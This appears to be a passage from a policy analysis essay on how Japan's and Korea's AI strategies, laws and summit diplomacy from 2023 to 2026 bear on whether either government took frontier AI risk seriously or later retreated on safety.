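President Lee spoke about AI at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 16 June, where Korea was one of five invited countries. Audouin (2026), in *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* on the Korean government's website, reported that Lee stressed the "utmost importance of sharing the fruits of technological advances" in AI with every country. Yoon had raised a similar worry about unequal access at Bletchley and in Seoul. The two presidents come from rival parties, so concern about the digital divide appears to be a settled theme of Korean diplomacy.

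Lee's speech is little evidence either way of whether he took frontier risk seriously. He was speaking in a session on development, at a time when rich countries were cutting aid, and the other guests were India, Brazil, Kenya and Egypt. A warning about rogue models would have been off the subject, even for a president who worried about them.

Korea reacted more strongly to Mythos, but mostly at home, where the science ministry promised Lee a Korean security model. Japan and Korea recognised the same danger within weeks of each other. Japan planned to inspect its systems with the best models it could get and to cooperate with their foreign developers, while Korea wanted a model that no foreign government could withhold.

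The Korean remedy could work, since a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software lets the hospital fix them before an attacker exploits them. But Korea already wanted more powerful models for industrial reasons, so officials could use the danger as another argument for what they were already doing. Their precautions are strong evidence that they were concerned about hackers, but poor evidence of conviction about AI, because the measures cost the AI industry nothing and may bring it contracts.

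How the ministry handles the finished model will be more informative. A tool that helps defenders find flaws will also help thieves find them, so a cautious government would test it thoroughly and restrict who could use it, even though this would delay its release and reduce its sales. The later measures, such as the proposed fund to help small firms, also deal more with security than with control over AI itself, though the task force on superintelligence may be an exception.

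### Whether concern in 2026 is evidence about 2023

A sceptic can accept almost all of this and still object that it comes three years too late, because neither Kishida in 2023 nor Yoon in 2024 could have been reacting to Mythos.

The reply is mostly right, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government had conviction about frontier risk in 2023. A government with that conviction would have perhaps a 90% chance of responding to Mythos with new measures, but one without it would still have perhaps a 75% chance, because a model that hacks as well as an expert would alarm almost any cabinet. The response is therefore only 1.2 times as likely with earlier conviction as without it, so seeing it raises the estimate of earlier conviction from 30% to 34%.

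Steps taken before Mythos are better evidence of concern about frontier risk, but there are few of them. Japan decided to expand its safety institute in December 2025, when the governing party was already asking for frontier models to be tested before release. This suggests that the concern existed several months before Mythos, when foreign governments were not pressing Japan on the issue, but not that it dates back to the Hiroshima AI Process.

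Takaichi included human control among her principles for AI in 2016, and she was economic security minister in Kishida's cabinet in 2023. But she did not lead the Hiroshima negotiations, and her earlier interest does not show that the government acted out of conviction.

The record from 2023 and 2024 adds little evidence that Japan or Korea took frontier risk seriously. Japan's AI Strategy Council listed cyberattacks among seven risks without giving them priority, and the government dropped the duties that the governing party had proposed for developers of the riskiest models. The evidence from Korea is somewhat stronger. Lee Jong-ho took an early interest in a testing framework, and the diplomats worked on the issue of weapons of mass destruction at the military AI summit.

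It would be just as wrong to take every mild response from those years as a sign of indifference. GPT-4 could write a plausible phishing email but could not do what Mythos can. A sensible government might have judged in 2023 that the danger was some years away, founded a small institute to watch for it, and acted when the evidence changed. Japan's record fits this description quite well, and it would be hard to call such a government unserious. But it would not have had frontier-risk conviction in 2023 as the thesis defines it, because it was not yet giving up much to reduce the danger.

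Internal papers could change this assessment far more than anything from 2026. The most useful would be a ministry's risk assessment, or the minutes of an advisory council, showing that officials asked for tests of weapons capabilities before any foreign government had suggested them. Suppose such a paper would exist in 30% of cases if a government had conviction and in 3% if it did not. Finding one would raise the estimated probability of conviction from 30% to 81%. A thorough search that found nothing would lower it only to 24%, because officials who worry about biological weapons don't always write it down.

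## Whether later promotion of AI was continuity or retreat

Premise 4, that promoting AI was already the domestic priority when Japan and Korea took up summit diplomacy, is largely true. It is easier to check than officials' private fears because both governments published their strategies. But it doesn't establish the sceptics' conclusion that the present enthusiasm for AI is continuity and that neither government has retreated on safety.

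### Japan's strategies in 2023 and 2024

Japanese governments had promoted AI for years. Ichikawa (2025), in *Japan's AI Governance Strategy*, dates the first strategies for AI innovation to the mid-2010s and connects them with the economy ministry's long tradition of industrial policy. According to Japan Up Close, the ministry judged in 2021 that Japan did not yet need binding rules for AI systems in general. It advised that any such rules considered later should not regulate the technology itself.

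The AI Strategy Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, from May 2023, begins with the opportunities. The council compared generative AI to the internal combustion engine. It thought the technology suited Japan, where people like robots and the workforce is shrinking, and it wanted a bold strategy "so as not to fall behind". But it listed leading the world's rule-making first among its basic concepts, followed by responding to risks and using AI. The OECD's description of the council's aims also puts leading the international discussion first, and puts building AI last.

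The council expected developers to assess their own risks, but it also suggested asking the most important developers directly for transparency and considering outside audits. If existing law proved inadequate, the government would consider a response with reference to other countries. The council left security matters to specialised parts of the government, so officials there may have been discussing weapons even though the council's list of risks omitted them.

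By the summer of 2024, proposed rules for AI developers had become much tougher. The governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had already proposed binding duties for developers of the riskiest models, and in May a Cabinet Office team also recommended regulating large foundation models, according to CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. On 1 August, Kishida opened the government's own discussions.

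The same politicians were promoting AI as energetically as before. In its April 2024 white paper, the LDP said it wanted Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and proposed limiting new rules to the "minimum necessary measures". Kishida promised that any law would be good for business and said officials had only just begun to discuss whether Japan needed one. The "most AI-friendly country" slogan, which now heads Japan's AI plans, therefore predates the Seoul summit, and the LDP adopted it while also proposing to regulate the riskiest models.

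### Japan's strategies since 2025

On 4 February 2025 an expert group under Japan's Cabinet Office published an interim report that dropped this proposal. Its members rejected rules aimed only at large foundation models and argued that any future regulation should depend on actual risk rather than model size. They preferred existing laws for each industry, voluntary measures, and a government body that would collect information about serious incidents without legal sanctions. In an overview of the report, the Cabinet Office said the aim was to make Japan the friendliest country for developing and using AI. According to CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, ministries have since been revising older rules that might burden AI.

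Hiroki Habuka, who wrote the CSIS paper on the interim report, considers the new position reasonable because AI mostly amplifies dangers that existing laws cover. This argument is good for fraud or privacy but weaker for frontier risk. Japan's ban on hacking, for example, does not require developers to check before release whether their models can hack.

Japan's cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* in December 2025. Its four policies are, in order, to use AI, build it, govern it and adapt society to it. The risks it lists include hallucinations, bias, crime, disinformation and cyberattacks, but not weapons or loss of control. It justifies government action on risks as a way to "dispel public anxiety" and encourage people to try AI, which suggests that officials were not motivated by fear of a catastrophe.

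The Government of Japan's July 2026 plan keeps the order and the slogan, and adds the measures that followed Mythos. The ruling party had asked for closer supervision two months earlier, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*.

| | May 2023 summary | 2024 proposals | December 2025 plan | July 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading goal | Lead international rule-making | The most AI-friendly country | The most AI-friendly country | The most AI-friendly country |
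| Frontier risk | Cyberattacks, as one of seven risks | Models that pose extreme risks | Cyberattacks, at the end of a list | Tests of frontier models, detailed cyber defences |
| Duties on developers | Assess their own risks | Binding rules for the largest or riskiest models | Guidelines and voluntary measures | Guidelines and voluntary measures, with the law under review |

The fall of governance from first place to third in the top row is weak evidence that Japan cared more about it in 2023. The council's first priority that year was leadership in making rules, which a government can want without fearing frontier AI. The documents also had different purposes. The council wrote days after Japan had hosted the G7, while the later plans carry out a law whose title is about promoting AI, so we would expect them to begin with promotion.

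Japan's November 2026 goal of ranking behind only the United States and China is more ambitious than being AI-friendly. A country where foreign companies do well can be AI-friendly, but ranking third requires strong domestic companies. According to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*, the revised security documents will call for less reliance on foreign AI and heavy investment in automated driving and physical AI, which controls robots and other machines. They will also aim for a technological lead that makes Japan indispensable to other countries. Japan has therefore continued to promote AI, but national independence has become a larger part of its purpose.

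### Korea's strategies under Yoon and Lee

Premise 4 is even better supported for Korea. According to Ramage, the science ministry's digital strategy of September 2022 promised "the world's best AI infrastructure" and set aside $770 million for AI chips. In June 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI met Yoon in Seoul, advised Korea to regulate AI products less and encouraged it to help set international standards. His advice was close to what Yoon's government was already doing.

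At a meeting about semiconductors on 9 April 2024, six weeks before the summit, Yoon pledged to make Korea one of the three leading AI countries. He promised about $7 billion for AI by 2027, plus a $1 billion fund for AI chip companies. In July a committee he chaired set targets for 70 per cent of companies and 40 per cent of manufacturers to be using AI in 2030. In September Korean companies pledged another $48.9 billion by 2027. The summit took place in the middle of this programme and did not noticeably interrupt it.

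Lee has kept and enlarged the ambition. Speaking to Korean residents in San Francisco in July 2026, he compared AI to the discovery of fire. He said Korea had so far learned from and followed other countries, but that he wanted it to become a leader "half a step ahead", according to The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026). Like the Japanese government, he wants his country to be indispensable to others. The day before he spoke, American and Korean technology companies had agreed deals that a presidential official valued at $950 billion. That is about nineteen times what Korean companies pledged under Yoon, though the two figures measure different things and neither is government money.

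| | Under Yoon, 2022 to 2024 | Under Lee, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading goal | One of the top three AI countries by 2027 | The same rank, and a leader "half a step ahead" |
| Frontier risk | One of nine research tasks; an institute whose remit includes loss of control | A Korean model against AI-assisted hacking; a task force on superintelligence |
| Duties on developers | Voluntary checks of reliability, under discussion in October 2023 | Risk management for the largest models, with no fines in the first year |

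In the last row, Korea moved in the opposite direction from Japan, from discussing voluntary checks to imposing a legal duty, although the duty so far affects only foreign companies. Neither president deserves much of the credit, because Parliament passed the law while Yoon was suspended and before Lee was elected. Lee's government then put it into force.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether Japan or Korea has retreated depends a good deal on which earlier level of commitment it is measured against.

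Summit texts set the highest baseline for measuring any retreat. At Seoul, ministers from both countries signed a warning about weapons and about models that evade human oversight. The plan that the Japanese cabinet adopted nineteen months later mentioned neither, but the two texts are hard to compare, because twenty-seven countries negotiated the first and the second is one government's programme for its own ministries. The Paris Call, which explicitly refers to loss of control, is a fairer comparison, and Japan very probably signed it in November 2026. If so, Japan has not retreated in what it signs abroad. The Paris lists do not establish whether the same is true of Korea.

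With domestic strategy as the baseline, whether Japan retreated depends on the starting year. The government asked about as much of developers in December 2025 as it had in May 2023, and in 2026 it did more about frontier risk. After August 2024, however, it dropped a proposal to bind the developers of the most powerful models. CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025) describes this as scaling back the country's 2024 ambitions. Japan has so far only partly reversed that change. In Korea, what the government asked of developers rose, measured from any year before the law passed.

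Japan's change in early 2025 was probably a retreat from a plan it had not yet adopted. The governing party and a team in the Cabinet Office had both recommended binding rules, and Prime Minister Kishida had opened talks on them, but he had not decided to legislate. Japan therefore broke no commitment, and if proposals carry no weight, it had nothing to retreat from. That strict view is hard to reconcile with the recommendations and the talks.

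Spending is the measure with the lowest baseline. Japan's recorded spending on safety has not fallen, but this is weak evidence against a retreat because its institute received so little in 2024 that almost any later sum would be an increase. Korea's spending on its institute is unclear.

### Whether continuity follows from premise 4

A government can change how strongly it promotes AI without changing its commitment to safety, and vice versa. This section therefore compares each separately, before and after the summits.

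- Premise 4, together with the recent record, establishes that P₁ and P₂ are both high.
- The claim that neither government retreated requires S₂ to be at least as high as S₁.

Changes in how hard a country promotes AI do not determine whether its policy towards developers tightens or loosens. Japan and Korea both promoted AI hard throughout the winter of 2024–25, yet policy towards developers tightened in Korea and loosened in Japan. On 26 December the Korean parliament imposed duties on the developers of the largest models. Six weeks later Japan's expert group published its advice against singling out such models.

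The sceptics' conclusion depends almost entirely on premise 3, that neither government had much frontier-risk conviction in the first place. If S₁ was close to zero, it could not fall far. Premise 4 adds only that promotion is not new. That refutes the view that Tokyo and Seoul took up industrial policy only after the summits, but it can't make up for weak evidence about what the governments believed.

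Promotion is some evidence of weak conviction, since a government that puts industry first may not accept burdens on its companies. The Korean minister who refused to slow down in September 2026 is a good example. But promoting industry conflicts with precaution only where a precaution burdens domestic companies. Neither Japan nor Korea had a frontier developer in 2023 or 2024, so both could have promoted their own industries while demanding a great deal from American companies. Japan's governing party came close to proposing this in 2024.

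Sceptics who think Japan and Korea took up AI safety for prestige should expect both to have dropped it once it stopped bringing any, as Larson and Shevchenko's account of Russia would suggest. Safety arguably went out of fashion in 2025, when the summit series that began at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit became the AI Action Summit in Paris, and then the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Japan's conduct matches the prediction only in part. The government abandoned binding rules at about that time, but in December 2025, before safety had returned to fashion, it decided to expand its AI safety institute.

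Sceptics can avoid the difficulty by saying that the two governments wanted a high rank in AI as a whole, and that summits, institutes and data centres all helped them pursue it. If so, we would expect them to promote AI steadily, while their safety work rose and fell according to what impressed other governments. This explanation fits Korea rather well, because Yoon's aides presented the summit as a step towards a place in the top three. But sceptics who adopt it can no longer claim that there was no retreat, since a government that treats safety as one of several routes to a high rank will neglect it whenever another route looks better.

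### Other explanations for the later emphasis

Factors other than status and weak conviction could explain why promotion became so prominent after 2024. The most familiar is the change in American policy in January 2025, when President Trump repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Habuka lists the repeal among the influences on Japan's interim report. The timing limits how much the repeal can explain, because the experts had already released their draft for public comment before late January, when the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with a cheap and capable model. They must have done most of their work while Biden was still president, although they knew from November that Trump would succeed him.

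Europe was also reconsidering strict regulation, partly because of a report on the European Union's weak competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan's light-touch regulatory plans back 'most AI-friendly nation' ambitions*, described Japan as joining a global shift. This suggests an explanation for why Japan's 2024 proposals gained support and then lost it. The governing party had long worried about an isolated AI market, which was a reason to regulate while Japan's partners were preparing strict rules and a reason not to once those partners relaxed their approach. Officials could therefore have changed course twice without changing their view of AI's dangers.

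If so, the 2024 proposals and their later abandonment are poor evidence of whether the government had conviction or lost it. This supports premise 3. It also supports rule-making interest over status as the motive, because a government seeking admiration for leading on safety had an opening in early 2025, when most of its competitors were giving up that role. But Japan Up Close also mentions pressures besides the wish to match other countries, including global concern about generative AI and complaints at home that the law let technology companies infringe copyright.

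Trade and alliance pressure from Washington can explain some of the increase in AI promotion since 2025, but not its origin, and it explains less about safety than one might expect. Chanlett-Avery and Lee write in an Asia Society publication that middle powers face growing pressure to align with either the American or the Chinese AI ecosystem. That gives a government good reason to want its own models, and the American restrictions on Mythos in 2026 made the reason much more concrete. But Korea was already seeking a place in the top three in AI before Trump returned to office, and it kept its safety duties on the largest models despite American lobbying.

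Fear of falling behind explains both why the two governments began promoting AI and why they later promoted it more. The Japanese council used almost those words in May 2023, and in December 2025 the cabinet wrote that Japan "cannot afford to fall behind". By July 2026 officials were reporting that the gaps between Japan and faster-growing countries in private investment and AI use had widened by 2025. The Diplomat (2025) traces Korea's drive for sovereign AI, meaning national control of everything from chips to services, to two external shocks. The first was ChatGPT, and Naver and LG responded with their own language models. Another article in The Diplomat (2025) pointed out that Samsung and SK Hynix made about 90 per cent of the specialised memory used in AI chips, while Korea had no globally competitive foundation model. Korea's weakness in models, despite its strength in memory, is probably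 enough to explain why it wanted to catch up, without a theory of status.

This explanation is compatible with premise 4 but weakens the argument sceptics base on it. ChatGPT alarmed industrial planners and created an audience for AI summits in the same few months, so promotion and diplomacy grew from a common cause, and neither need have been a cover for the other. Fear of falling behind is also at least as much about income and dependence as about rank, although Korean officials in particular tend to express it as a ranking.

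### What the changes of leader reveal

Kishida announced his departure within weeks of opening the talks on regulation, and the lighter law came under his successor, Ishiba. The binding rules may have failed partly for lack of votes. The LDP lost its majority in the general election of October 2024, and Habuka thinks the divided parliament made ambitious legislation very difficult. The change of prime minister seems a weaker explanation, because there was more continuity among the people in charge of AI policy. Masaaki Taira, who led the party's AI project team in 2024, was Ishiba's digital minister in February 2025, when Sakamaki reported him repeating the goal of making Japan the most AI-friendly nation.

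Japan's three prime ministers in these years all promoted AI. Over the same period, their party first proposed binding rules for frontier developers, then accepted voluntary ones, and in May 2026 moved back towards stronger oversight. Knowing which party governed Japan would therefore have helped predict its policy on promotion but not on safety.

The change of president in Korea is more informative because Lee came from the rival party and could have dropped the top-three goal with little political risk, particularly after Yoon's disgrace. Lee kept the goal, so promoting AI is very likely a national priority that the main parties share, as premise 4 requires.

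But Korea's safety measures also survived under Lee, whose government kept the institute and brought the duties on the largest models into force. Sceptics who treat the survival of the top-three goal as proof of a deep commitment have a fairly good reason not to treat the safety measures the same way. A government must act to repeal a law or close an institute, whereas an industrial programme ends if nobody renews its funding. Lee's party also held a majority in the parliament that passed the law, so he did not inherit it from opponents.

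Korea's next decision on enforcement should be better evidence of whether it has retreated. The law's first year, during which no fines are imposed, ends in January 2027. Lee's government will then have to decide whether to enforce the law's duties against American developers while still seeking their investment.
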